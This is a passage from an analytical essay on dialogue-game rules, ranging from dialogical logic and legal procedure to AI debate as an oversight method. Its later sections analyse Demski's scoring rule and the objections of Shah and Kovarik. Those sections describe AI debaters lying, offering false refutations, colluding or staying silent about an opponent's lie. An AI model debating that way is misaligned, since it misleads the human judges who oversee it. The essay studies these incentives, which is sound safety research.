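1. Alice wins A. Bob states "not not p", she attacks it with "not p", and he attacks that with p. She hasn't answered his first challenge yet, so she goes back and answers it with p.
2. Alice wins "if A then B". Bob states A, and she challenges it by stating "not not p". If he answers with p, she states B and defends it with p. If he attacks with "not p" instead, she states B, he asks for a half, and she states "not p". He has to attack this with p, and she can then turn p against his own "not p".
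3. Alice loses B on its own. Bob asks for a half, she uses her one answer on "not p", and he states p.

A judge who accepted the first two verdicts and reasoned from them would reach a claim that Alice can't win when she argues for it directly. Verdicts in the tonk game failed to combine because of an odd connective, but every connective here is ordinary, so the structural rules must be the cause.

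### Hodges's complaint

If small changes in the rules have such large effects, anyone who relies on these games should be able to explain why one set of rules is better than another. The logician Wilfrid Hodges doubts they can. According to Rahman (2022), in *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules*, Hodges asks what "story" could motivate treating logic as a game, and concludes that the approach may have some psychological interest but lacks a philosophical or mathematical foundation. On this view, the only reason to allow a player one answer rather than two is that doing so produces the logic we wanted.

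Rahman replies that Hodges is wrong to start with winning strategies and ask what the story about players adds to them. Rahman starts with the exchange of challenges and answers, and holds that to understand a statement is to know how to do what a challenger may ask of you. He borrows an example from Martin-Löf, in which a child says "I can swim", the mother says "show me", and the child swims. On this view, structural rules help determine what a claim commits the speaker to. The classical and intuitionistic "or" have the same particle rule, but the structural rules let a speaker change which half she defends only with the classical one.

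This explains well why changing a structural rule changes what a claim means. It helps less in choosing between rules, because the players of N also know what a challenger may ask of them. Alama wrote in 2013 that the field lacked a compelling defence of some rule sets over others, and Rahman's reply doesn't clearly supply one. Felscher did try to justify the intuitionistic rules, using the notions of contention, hypothesis and relevance. Uckelman and colleagues quote the logician Erik Krabbe's observation that people who study dialogue logic want their systems to yield a well-known logic so that they can publish their papers. They hold that the rules of N are as well justified as the classical rules until somebody defends the fifth rule on grounds other than the logic it produces.

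Designers of AI debates can choose rules more freely than many dialogical logicians can. Those logicians want the game to explain what validity is, so it would be circular for them to choose the rules by checking which sentences come out valid. A debate designer already has a standard outside the game, whether the claim is true, and can choose whatever rules make true claims win. By that standard N is a bad game, because an honest Alice can't even get from "p and q" to p.

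### Two arguments that attack each other

Repetition matters just as much in games where the moves are whole arguments. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory based only on which arguments attack which, regardless of their content. Suppose two witnesses each testify that the other is lying. Their arguments, A and B, attack each other, and no other arguments are involved.

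Dung's theory has several standards for accepting an argument. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) uses them to judge dialogues between software agents. A set of arguments is *admissible* if it doesn't attack itself and it attacks everything that attacks it. By this standard A is acceptable because {A} attacks B in return, and B is acceptable for the same reason. A stricter standard accepts only the *grounded* set. When the number of arguments is finite, one can build this set by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding every argument whose attackers are all attacked by the set, and repeating until there is nothing to add. Every argument here is attacked, so the grounded set is empty.

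We can turn both standards into games. Alice puts forward an argument, and the players take turns attacking the argument just made until one has no move and loses.

- In the lenient game, Alice may repeat an argument and Bob may not. Alice says A, Bob replies with B, and Alice says A again. Bob has used B, and nothing else attacks A, so she wins. If she starts with B, she wins in the same way.
- In the strict game, Bob may repeat an argument and Alice may not. Alice says A and Bob replies with B. Only A attacks B, and she has used it, so she loses. She loses with B for the same reason.

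The lenient game tests whether Alice's argument belongs to an admissible set, provided that the arguments she relies on don't attack themselves or each other. If it does, the set contains a reply to every attack, and she can keep using those replies until Bob runs out of new attacks. Without this condition, she could win with an argument that attacks itself. Bob would use the argument to attack hers, she would reply with the same argument, and he wouldn't be allowed to use it again.

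The strict game tests for membership of the grounded set. Alice can't repeat an argument within a line of defence, so each line must end in an argument that Bob can't attack. Fan and Toni express the difference with trees that show all the attacks and replies. The tree for A is a single endless line, A, B, A, B and so on. It meets their condition for admissibility, but for the grounded set they also require the tree to be finite. An endless exchange therefore counts in Alice's favour when the test is admissibility, but against her when it is membership of the grounded set, as it does in Felscher's game.

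In the lenient game, Alice can defend both A and B in two separate debates, using {A} in one and {B} in the other. The combined set {A, B} attacks itself, so it isn't admissible. Winning with A shows only that a person could accept A and hold a consistent position that answers every objection. The same can be true of B, just as two detectives can each have a coherent theory of a murder while naming different killers. A contradiction arises only if the judge treats each win as proof that the argument is correct and then accepts both conclusions.

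The judge can't learn from either game which witness lied, because nothing in the two arguments settles it, but new evidence can. Suppose an undisputed recording shows that the second witness is lying, and call this argument C. Alice can then win with A even in the strict game, by answering B with C. She can't win with B in either game, because Bob replies with C and she has no answer.

The strict game can also reject an argument that deserves to win. Suppose the first witness instead says that everyone who testifies today is lying, which undermines the first witness's own testimony as well as the second's. The second witness still says that the first is lying. Now A attacks both itself and B, while B attacks only A. In the lenient game, Alice can win with B but not with A. In the strict game, she loses with B too, because Bob replies with A and she may not repeat B. She could reply with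 A, since it attacks itself, but Bob would then attack it with B, and she would have no permitted reply.

Fan and Toni describe a third standard, *ideal*, that handles this case better. It accepts an admissible set if every largest possible admissible set contains it. When A defeats itself, {B} is the only largest admissible set, so B passes and Alice can answer A by repeating B. With the original two equally matched witnesses, {A} and {B} are both largest admissible sets, so neither argument passes and neither witness can win by repetition.

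## Logical and procedural admissibility

A designer has to ask whether a move is logically admissible and whether it is procedurally admissible. Dung's test for an "admissible" set of arguments answers neither question. It takes the arguments and attacks as given, so it ignores whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises (logical admissibility). It also ignores whose turn it is, what the players said earlier and how long a speaker may go on (procedural admissibility).

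Both questions come up in Henry Prakken's models of argument, where a rule of procedure sometimes overrides good reasoning.

### Persuasion dialogues

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) studies persuasion dialogues, in which two people try to change each other's minds. In its example, Paul says his car is safe, and Olga asks why. He says it has an airbag. She grants that, but objects that newspapers recently reported airbags going off without cause. He grants that newspapers reported this, but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. She then argues that the car isn't safe because its top speed is very high.

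Each player has a public list of commitments. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's list, and offering an argument adds its premises and its conclusion. Retracting a statement removes it, and asking "why?" leaves the lists unchanged. Commitments needn't match beliefs. For example, a suspect who knows he is guilty can still plead innocence.

Every move after the first must reply to one of the other player's earlier moves, and the reply must either attack that move or surrender to it:

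| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | "Why p?" | Concede p |
| "Why p?" | An argument for p | Retract p |
| An argument | "Why?" about a premise, or a counterargument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

Labelling each move "in" or "out" determines the outcome. A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. Paul is ahead while his opening claim is in; otherwise Olga is. Her "why?" puts the claim out, and his airbag argument brings it back in. Her argument from newspaper reports puts it out again, and his doubts about newspapers bring it back in. Her argument about top speed then puts it out once more, so Olga wins if they stop there.

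Prakken also uses the labels to define relevance. An attack is relevant only if it changes the status of the opening claim, and so changes who is ahead. A surrender is relevant if an attack in the same place would have been. If Olga had brought up the top speed before Paul could reply to her newspaper reports, the move would have been irrelevant because she was already ahead. Prakken also offers a looser rule that would let her add it then as a second, independent way of winning. He thinks this suits settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers can't reply at once.

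Relevance in this sense depends only on a move's position. Prakken admits that "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" might count as relevant.

He proves that the labels agree with the logic behind the arguments if nobody surrenders and the players have made every counterargument that the stated premises allow. Paul is then ahead exactly when the premises still standing justify his claim. The second condition is hard to meet, and some rules make it impossible. For example, Olga's best objection to Paul's first argument may become available only after he has said something else. If the rules allow one reply per move and she has already replied to that argument, she can never raise the objection.

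Two sensible rules can also combine to rule out a good reply. Suppose one rule requires every move to be relevant and another requires each player's commitments to be consistent. Paul says his car is safe because its brakes and tyres are good.

1. Olga asks why he thinks the brakes are good. He says that a garage serviced the car in May.
2. She asks why she should believe that. Instead of defending it, he gives another reason to trust the brakes, which is that the car stopped quickly in a test this morning.
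3. She argues that the tyres are bad, because no garage serviced the car in May.

Paul has a good answer. If a car missed its service but stopped quickly this morning, the missed service doesn't show that its tyres are bad. But this answer uses the missed service as a premise, and he is still committed to saying that the service took place, so the consistency rule bars it. The relevance rule bars him from retracting the earlier statement, because he has already replaced it with a different reason and retracting it can't change who is ahead. He should have retracted it one turn earlier. Prakken gives this pattern in symbols to show that a player may be unable to win even though the premises still standing justify his claim.

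### A judge who rules on procedure

In a persuasion dialogue, nobody can force a party to concede, but in court the parties have to persuade a judge, who can decide against them even if they never concede. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds such a judge and divides the dispute into two phases. During the argumentation phase, the judge may rule a move illegal, decide who has to prove a disputed point, or end the phase, but may not argue. During the decision phase, only the judge speaks, and does so by making arguments.

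In the main example, a plaintiff claims 500 euros under a sales contract, and the defendant denies signing it. The judge rules that the plaintiff must prove the signature genuine. He points to three known signatures of hers that look the same, and she produces one that looks different. She also says she was insane when she agreed, and shows a court document declaring her so. He disputes the document, but because it looks official, the judge rules that he must prove it isn't genuine. He produces a laboratory report that it is a forgery, but the judge refuses to admit the report because it arrived too late. The plaintiff then argues that he couldn't have known about her insanity because she looked normal throughout the negotiations. The judge allows this argument but rejects it in the decision because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, so the plaintiff loses.

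The ruling on the report determined the winner. Prakken shows that the plaintiff has a winning strategy if the report counts, and that the defendant has one if it doesn't.

The judge rejected the plaintiff's last two arguments in different ways. The judge ruled the report illegal, which removed it from the dispute without anyone having to consider whether its findings were correct. The judge answered the argument that she looked normal by pointing out what it failed to establish. So the verdict gives us a reason to doubt that the plaintiff couldn't have known, but no reason to think that the court document was genuine. Anyone who reads a verdict as evidence needs to know which of the rejected arguments the judge weighed.

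Prakken distinguishes the rules a judge enforces, such as filing deadlines, from the rules of the dialogue game. He regards the game's rules as rational for any adjudication, whereas deadlines belong to a particular legal system. He would let the parties argue about a procedural ruling before the judge makes it, but not challenge it afterwards, because the ruling is supposed to settle the matter.

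A judge who can assign the burden of proof could also stop the endless "why?", which Prakken calls "filibustering", by requiring the challenger to argue that the claim is false. Bob would then have to give a reason why the last jar doesn't hold 8 coins. This would stop him from stalling, but it would also hurt an honest Bob who has a reasonable doubt but no evidence yet.

Evidence law has long separated the two questions. Trautman (1952), in *Logical or Legal Relevancy*, quotes the legal scholar James Thayer's principle that everything logically probative should be admitted "unless a clear ground of policy or law excludes it". A love letter from the accused to the victim's wife is relevant to a murder charge, even though linking it to the killing takes five inferences. But under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, printed in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), a court may exclude relevant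 evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value. These include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay and wasting time. The legal text *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* explains that the first three threaten the jury's ability to find the facts, while delay and wasted time affect only the court's efficiency. When evidence takes a party unfairly by surprise, a note to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 403. Excluding Relevant Evidence for Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* (2014) recommends postponing the case rather than excluding the evidence. A judge with that option might have given the defendant time to study the late laboratory report.

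### Why the rules must allow false moves

Good and bad reasoning can each fall on either side of the rules:

| | The rules allow it | The rules bar it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | "The two halves hold 20 coins each, so the jars hold 40." | "The laboratory found that the document is a forgery, so it proves nothing" (submitted too late) |
| **Unsound reasoning** | "She looked normal, so I couldn't have known that she was insane." | "The two halves hold 20 coins each, so the jars hold 41." |

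A rule that bars valid arguments because small errors in their premises could overturn them would add more examples to the top right cell.

The rules of the jar game can bar the argument in the bottom right cell because the judge can check the addition without opening a jar. "The halves hold 20 and 21, so the jars hold 41" passes this check, as it should, because the conclusion follows from the counts. Its only fault is that one count is false. To enforce a rule against false counts, the judge would already have to know the right ones, which would make the debate unnecessary.

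Outside arithmetic, bad reasoning can be just as hard to recognise in advance. For example, inferring from the defendant's normal appearance that the plaintiff couldn't have known about her insanity seems reasonable until somebody mentions the register. Only someone who had already thought of the register could have written a rule against that inference. The rules therefore have to leave finding falsehoods to the opponent and check things that are visible without knowing the answer, such as whose turn it is, which move a reply answers, how long the reply is and whether the numbers add up.

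Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, makes a similar distinction between inferential and procedural adequacy in competitive student debating. An argument has inferential adequacy to the extent that it helps establish whether a claim is true. Its procedural adequacy depends on how fully, openly and carefully the debate tests it. Jacobs observes that the standards for a good argument are notoriously difficult to apply, and values models of debate because they spell out procedures for deciding whether an argument is good.

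Some designers have tried to check more than a move's form. Prakken reviews a family of protocols from researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool that let players claim only what they can support with an argument. Under the strictest setting, a player's argument must hold up against the available counterarguments. Prakken tested the dispute about Paul's car under one of these protocols, with two settings for Olga, and each time only one player could develop a case. In the first, Olga could claim anything she had an argument for. The protocol then forced her to answer "my car is safe" with "it isn't", and Paul never got to mention the airbag. In the second, she had to meet the strictest standard, so she couldn't claim that the car was unsafe at all.

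These rules also depend on what players privately believe, which their opponents can't check. A rule that prevents weak claims by silencing one side can defeat its own purpose, because the judge needs two developed cases to compare.

### Circular arguments

"The jars hold 41 coins, because the jars hold 41 coins" is a valid argument, since the conclusion must be true if the premise is. It also begs the question, which means it assumes what it is supposed to prove. *Question-Begging Under A Non-Foundational Model of Argument* (Suber, 1994) finds that such arguments are formally valid and shouldn't persuade anyone, although they often do.

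It is hard to find a purely logical reason to ban question-begging arguments. Textbooks often say that an argument begs the question if any doubt about its conclusion applies equally to its premises. This standard could count every valid argument as question-begging, because anyone who doubts the conclusion of a valid argument ought to doubt its premises too, a point Suster (2020) credits to John Stuart Mill. Caravello reports that Richard Robinson argued in 1971 that begging the question is not a fallacy and that the ban is just a rule of an old-fashioned competitive game. Caravello adds that Roy Sorensen disagrees.

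A debate designer could accept Robinson's view and still want the rule. Suppose Bob can attack a statement only by asking "why?", and he may ask this only once about each statement, to prevent endless questioning. Alice claims that there are 41 coins, Bob asks why, and she answers, "Because there are 41 coins." The limit prevents Bob from questioning that statement again, so Alice wins, and she could defend any other claim the same way.

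Charles Hamblin, who helped to begin the modern study of formal dialogues, proposed two rules to prevent such circles. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, set them out:

- A player may ask "why S?" only if the other player is committed to S and the questioner isn't.
- A player who answers with reasons may use only statements to which both players are already committed.

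Suppose Bob asks "why A?" and Alice answers "B, and if B then A". Under the second rule, Bob must already be committed to B. The first rule then stops him from asking "why B?", so Alice can't complete the circular argument by answering with A.

These rules would put an honest debater at a serious disadvantage. If Bob asks why there are 40 coins, Alice can't answer that each half holds 20 until he has accepted those counts. He won't accept them if he wants to win. The copying rule caused the same problem.

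Woods and Walton also found a dialogue that obeys both rules and still looks circular. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the witness is honest if the diary is genuine, and that the diary is genuine if the witness is honest. Alice accepts that the witness is honest and that the diary is genuine, while Bob at first accepts only that the diary is genuine. He asks why the witness is honest, Alice cites the diary, and he is convinced. Later he doubts the diary, withdraws his commitment to it and asks why it is genuine. Alice cites the witness's honesty, which he now accepts, and he accepts the diary again.

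Bob's trust in each now seems to rest on the other, but Woods and Walton leave open whether anyone has committed a fallacy. Bob was entitled to change his mind, and he may have had other reasons to trust the witness. Woods and Walton find circularity fairly easy to define when players can never withdraw a commitment, but much harder when they can.

A 1979 game by Mackenzie has a less restrictive rule, as Prakken describes it. A player may not give as a reason a statement that the other player is still challenging. Say Alice claims p, and Bob asks why. If she offers q and he asks why q, she can't answer with p. But she can introduce a new fact, even if Bob hasn't accepted it. A judge could enforce the rule by reading the transcript, without knowing whether p is true.

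Prakken points out that Mackenzie's rule doesn't work when players may go back and try alternative replies. It also doesn't cover circles that run through several arguments. For example, a player might defend a statement with an argument and then, when the opponent attacks that argument, use the same statement to answer the attack. Prakken isn't sure that a protocol should ban every circle, since one group of researchers lets players support a premise with itself to show that it counts as known in the dialogue.

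### Where the border blurs

An objection to a move is procedural if changing only who makes the move, when, or at what length could remove the objection. Otherwise it is logical. The laboratory report would have been acceptable earlier in the case, so the objection to it was procedural. "The halves hold 20 coins each, so the jars hold 41" is bad reasoning whoever says it and whenever, so the objection to it is logical. Under Mackenzie's rule, Alice can't use p to support q while Bob is challenging p, but she could have done so before he challenged it, so that objection is procedural too.

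This test works better for moves than for rules. In the logic games, the seemingly procedural rule about how many times Alice may answer a challenge helps determine whether she can win "p or not p", and so whether the game expresses classical or intuitionistic logic. The two logics disagree about whether her second answer is good reasoning, so we can't simply call it good reasoning that a strict rule happens to bar.

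Prakken's court has a similar rule. He builds a logic into the protocol by barring the player who has to prove a point from repeating an argument in the same line of dispute. That player has the burden of persuasion, which means losing the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the plaintiff has three matching signatures, the defendant has one that differs, and the two sides' evidence is equally strong. If the plaintiff has to prove that the signature is genuine, he can't repeat his argument after the defendant replies, and he loses the point unless the judge finds his evidence stronger. If the defendant has to prove that it isn't genuine, only the plaintiff may repeat his argument, so he wins the point. A legal ruling on who has the burden therefore changes which conclusion counts as justified, even though the arguments are the same.

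The distinction is still useful when something outside the rules determines the right answer. The number of coins in the jars doesn't depend on who has the burden of proof or how often Alice may repeat herself. A designer can therefore judge a rule about burdens or repetition by whether true claims win and false ones lose under it, even if nobody can say whether the rule is logical or procedural.

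## When every argument has an answer: the last-word problem

The most ordinary move in a debate is a reply to what the other side has just said, and no protocol could ban it without ending the debate. Requiring Bob to give reasons stops his unlimited "why?", and a limit on repetition stops the stalling in the logic games. But neither rule stops a debater who convinces the judge with a new reason every time. If both debaters can always find a convincing reply, right or wrong, whoever speaks last wins.

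### Defeaters and false defeaters

A defeater is an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with a proposal or with another argument. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) defends AI debate by assuming that bad proposals and bad arguments always have defeaters. The assumption about proposals comes from Stuart Armstrong, who had asked whether a world could be terrible by our standards in a way that nobody could explain to us.

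In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) thinks that a full explanation of what is wrong with a world might well be impossible, because a powerful AI could build a world whose bad features lie beyond what anyone can describe to us. But he thinks a trustworthy AI could always give us a summary. Our values come from us, so it is hard to see how a world could violate them if nobody could tell us, even roughly, which value it violates. One reader objected that people recognise bad art without being able to say why. Armstrong is also very sceptical that we can get trustworthy AI.

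Demski wants a version that doesn't need a trustworthy AI. An AI trained to find flaws in proposals would learn to make objections that persuade us, and we have no independent way to tell which objections are valid. So Demski also assumes that bad arguments have defeaters, including bad arguments offered as defeaters. If Bob raises a misleading objection to Alice's proposal, Alice can explain why it is misleading.

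This requires more of the judge than Armstrong's assumption does. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, the flaw must have a simple description, and the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. Armstrong gives a reason to expect that a simple description exists, but not that the judge will see that it fits.

The assumption also doesn't protect good arguments. A false defeater is a reply that convinces the judge even though nothing is wrong with the argument it attacks. Demski gives the deliberately silly example of a judge who properly checks the length of a travel route unless the AI calls the route "democratic" or "peaceful", in which case the judge approves it without checking. Another commenter gives a more realistic example, a street argument about whether the universe needs a god to explain it. One person asks who created god, the other answers that god has always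 existed, the first asks why the universe can't have always existed, and so on. Each reply sounds good at the time, and fully explaining what is wrong with the bad ones would take much longer than saying them.

Suppose every argument, good or bad, has a convincing reply. Then the last speaker wins, whether their claim is true or false. This holds both when the debate has a fixed number of turns and when it ends with probability p after each turn. In the second case, the first speaker also speaks last with probability 1/(2 − p), or about 53% when p is 10%.

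Convincing false replies are therefore a degenerate type of move, and a judge cannot enforce a ban on them, just as with false counts in the jar game.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, bases his account of argument on the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government because it doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise hers either. The first then justifies that refusal by calling her government a terrorist one. If the exchange stops there, he wins under Dung's theory, because no argument in the example attacks his last one. In an actual quarrel, the second person would surely have had an answer. Speaking last is good evidence of being right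 only if the other side had time to reply and couldn't.

### A penalty for being refuted

Demski tries to solve the problem by making debaters prefer to stop. One side opens with a proposal, and the two sides then take turns until neither has more to say or the debate ends at random. The judge scores each statement when it is made, assuming that nothing will refute it later. A convincing defeater earns its speaker 1 point and takes 2 from the other debater. Conceding and saying something unconvincing both score 0.

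In Demski's example, somebody asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI proposes buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second AI concedes. Each AI finishes on −1. Both would have scored 0 if the second had conceded at the start, so the objection leaves the first AI a point worse off even though its proposal survives.

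Let q be the probability that the opponent refutes a reply. A reply earns 1 point but loses 2 if refuted, so it is worth 1 − 2q on average, ignoring any points the debater might win back later. Conceding is better once q exceeds one half. If the penalty were 1 instead of 2, a reply would be worth 1 − q, which is never less than 0, so a debater would never gain by conceding, even when refutation was certain.

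The debate may also end before the opponent can answer. If the probability of this is p, a reply is worth 1 − 2(1 − p)q under Demski's rule and 1 − (1 − p)q under the milder one. The last two columns of the table use p = 10%.

| Chance that the opponent would refute the reply | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 1, debate may end | Penalty of 2, debate may end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
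| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The bottom row shows why Demski rejects a penalty of 1. A lie that the opponent would certainly expose still has positive value, because the liar may get the last word by luck. The penalty of 2 removes this incentive as long as the chance of ending is below one half.

Because points accumulate, a debater who has already told one lie has no extra reason to tell another. If the judge instead decides only at the end, a losing debater may as well try anything.

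Demski concludes that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. If Bob always exposes false replies and concedes to true ones, Alice does best by making only true replies. But this doesn't rule out other equilibria in which both debaters lie.

The rule also applies to honest replies, which the opponent may answer with a false defeater. Suppose opponents refute 30% of lies and 10% of true replies. With a penalty of 2, a lie is worth 0.4 on average, so debaters gain by lying. With a penalty of 5, a lie is worth −0.5 and a true reply 0.5, so debaters gain only from true replies. In general, if opponents refute lies with probability t and true replies with a smaller probability f, any penalty between 1/t and 1/f works when the debate can't end early.

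So the number 2 isn't special, but a designer would need some idea of these probabilities to choose a better one. The probabilities vary by topic and depend on how often opponents reply, which in turn depends on the penalty. Demski roughly estimates that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. A general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

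### Shah's objections

In a long reply to Demski in the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected, among other things, that the penalty can protect a liar. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob knows a true defeater. If Alice has a 60% chance of answering it with a false defeater, speaking up is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to Bob, so he concedes and the lie stands. With a penalty of 1, speaking up would be worth 0.4, and the judge would at least hear what was wrong with the lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". To prevent it, the chance of a successful false defeater would have to be below 50% in every case, which he called a high bar.

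Shah also argued that if every argument has a defeater, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. A defeater is a statement that beats another statement, whether or not the other statement is honest. Normally an honest debater would eventually say something that nobody could answer, which would distinguish honesty from dishonesty. If this never happens, the debaters have no way to tell from the game which statements are honest, and every honest strategy has an equivalent that lies at least some of the time. Shah suspected that the debaters would either settle into a pattern where the first speaker says anything at all and the second concedes, or keep replying until one of them got the last word.

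If honest arguments do run out of defeaters, Shah sees no need for special scoring. Suppose Bob can find three convincing false objections to Alice's true claim, but not a fourth. If the debate is long enough for Alice to answer all three, she makes the last convincing argument and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring. Honest arguments run out of defeaters in the jar game because it ends when the judge opens a jar. If the debate is too short, Bob's third objection may be the last thing the judge hears. When some arguments run out of defeaters and others never do, Shah expects that honesty will usually be the better strategy but that a dishonest one will sometimes do equally well.

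Demski doubted that a longer debate is enough, because Bob needn't object to anything Alice has said. In his example, Alice says 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks this down into 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob replies that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. Alice asks which of her steps is wrong. Bob says he doesn't know, since her argument may be enormous, and asks which of his steps is wrong. If the debate now turns to his argument, he can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever.

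In the jar game Bob can't do this, because he has to challenge one of Alice's counts. Shah had in mind a similar protocol, in which each side must dispute a specific part of the other's argument. He also suggested examining both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take about twice the work. Limiting the depth of an argument, as in the rules OpenAI later tried, would also end Bob's chain.

Shah had argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies that every correct answer can be broken down into steps a judge could check. Demski asked him to suppose that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no surviving evidence shows it. "Fish" is then the true answer, but no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't produce that answer, and said the best reply would be that we can't settle the question with our current information. He eventually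 conceded that the assumption doesn't seem to imply what he had claimed.

In an edit to the essay, Demski calls his analysis "pretty weird" and says he hasn't given much of an argument for his scoring rule over ordinary scoring. He had introduced the penalty to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. If a dishonest debater can do that, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play, even with the penalty. If convincing lies run out, ordinary scoring already works, so the penalty would be useful only in some odd situation between the two.

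### Keeping the rewards opposed

With a penalty of 1, the game is zero-sum, but with a penalty of 2, each successful reply reduces the debaters' combined score. Vojtech Kovarik, whose argument Demski quotes, thinks such changes will very likely break AI debate.

Kovarik imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If we assume the debater starts with an even chance of winning, which rises to 55% when the judge isn't confused, then a debater who speaks up wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% of the time and confuses the judge 10% of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, speaking up is clearly better than keeping quiet. If a confused judge makes both debaters lose, the debater who speaks up loses 50.5% of the time and would do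 slightly better by keeping quiet about the flaw.

Kovarik grants that a penalty for confusing debates might make ordinary human discussions more productive. But he argues that once the debaters' interests aren't fully opposed, each has to weigh exposing the other's flaws against keeping their combined reward high. He suggests testing any proposed rule by imagining that the debaters are greedy and extremely clever humans.

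Demski accepts that this applies to his own game when the debaters aren't already honest. If false defeaters are always available, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by hurting the other but both do better if neither does. A debater can make a move that gains 1 point and makes the opponent lose 2, and the opponent can then do the same. A debater who doubts the opponent's honesty therefore has good reason to resign as early as possible.

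Honest debaters resign early too. If Alice opens with a good answer, an honest Bob has nothing to object to and concedes. The judge would see the same short exchange if Alice had lied and Bob were afraid to say so. Early concessions also leave little training data for the later parts of the debate, where debaters need to learn to refute dishonest objections.

Demski replies that people who worry about collusion are treating the training process too much like a person. A system that is rewarded in training only for the next step or two will take a point whenever it can, just as it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a fair answer to the worry that the debaters might reach an understanding. But in Shah's example, Bob has a reason to keep quiet about Alice's lie even without an understanding, because he can see by looking one reply ahead that she will probably refute him.

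Demski also sees one advantage in rewards that aren't zero-sum. In ordinary debate, when the first speaker gives the best answer, the second is supposed to look for a plausible lie, so even if researchers could detect lying inside an AI system, they couldn't punish every lie without disrupting the training. In Demski's game both debaters are supposed to be honest, so a penalty for lying would help. Shah replied that both debaters can also be honest in ordinary debate if they answer simultaneously. Demski granted that this could be an equilibrium, though a weak one, since a debater who would otherwise have to concede loses nothing by lying. For now Kovarik's position looks stronger, because the risk of silence follows directly from the scoring, while the advantage Demski describes depends on a lie detector nobody has.

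### Refusing to engage

In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), Handfield, Garcia and colleagues study a game in which silence can be the best strategy even for debaters who want the truth. Two debaters hold opinions on several propositions, usually three, which allows eight combinations of true and false. One combination, chosen at random, is correct. Each argument rules out some combinations. For example, "p, therefore q" rules out those in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose combination has been ruled out moves to a remaining one that requires the fewest changes of opinion.

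The debaters want to end up with true beliefs, but they dislike changing their minds. A debater's payoff is w × v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs they end up with, d is the number of times they change their mind, and w is how much they care about truth. A debater with w = 3, for example, would accept up to three changes of opinion to gain one true belief.

Handfield and colleagues give the debaters sixteen strategies for choosing arguments, plus a seventeenth, Exit, which ends the debate for both. They call Exit and two of the others "refusenik" strategies because they never make anyone change their mind. Suppose Alice thinks the shop is closed and Bob thinks the bus is running. Alice argues that if the shop is open, then the bus is running. Her argument is valid and made at the proper time, but it excludes only the case in which the shop is open and the bus isn't running. Neither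 of them believed that, so neither has to reconsider anything.

When the debaters care little about truth, the equilibrium is almost always for both to choose Exit. On average, half of their beliefs are then correct, no better than when they started. This holds even though Handfield and colleagues look for the equilibrium that is best for truth whenever there are several.

Errors make refusal much more common. In one version of the game, a debater's invalid argument may succeed and rule out the correct combination, and further arguments can then lead both debaters away from the truth. If this happens often enough, Exit becomes the best choice under a wide range of conditions, and debaters have to care far more about truth before they will risk an argument. Bob faces a similar choice under Demski's rule when false defeaters are common, because arguing exposes him to a loss that he can avoid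 by conceding.

Caring more about truth can leave both debaters with fewer true beliefs. Under some conditions no pair of fixed strategies is stable, so the debaters have to choose among strategies at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent among their own strategies. If Bob starts to care more about truth, Alice must less often choose the strategies that would help him find it, or he would no longer be indifferent. The same applies to Bob's choices when Alice cares more.

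Handfield and colleagues model people who have a stake in their own opinions. An AI debater rewarded only for winning wouldn't have that stake. In ordinary zero-sum debate, refusing to engage means losing, so Exit would be a poor strategy. The risk returns when a designer rewards silence more than a failed objection, as Demski's rule does.

### How hard it is to find a convincing lie

After the exchange with Shah, Demski fell back on the weaker assumption that every claim may have a convincing counterargument, but false counterarguments are much harder to find than true ones. Debaters might then become honest in practice, even though perfect players wouldn't. Demski added that a debater trained to be honest might stay honest, because small steps towards lying would produce only clumsy lies, which the opponent would expose. Shah accepted that one could make such an argument.

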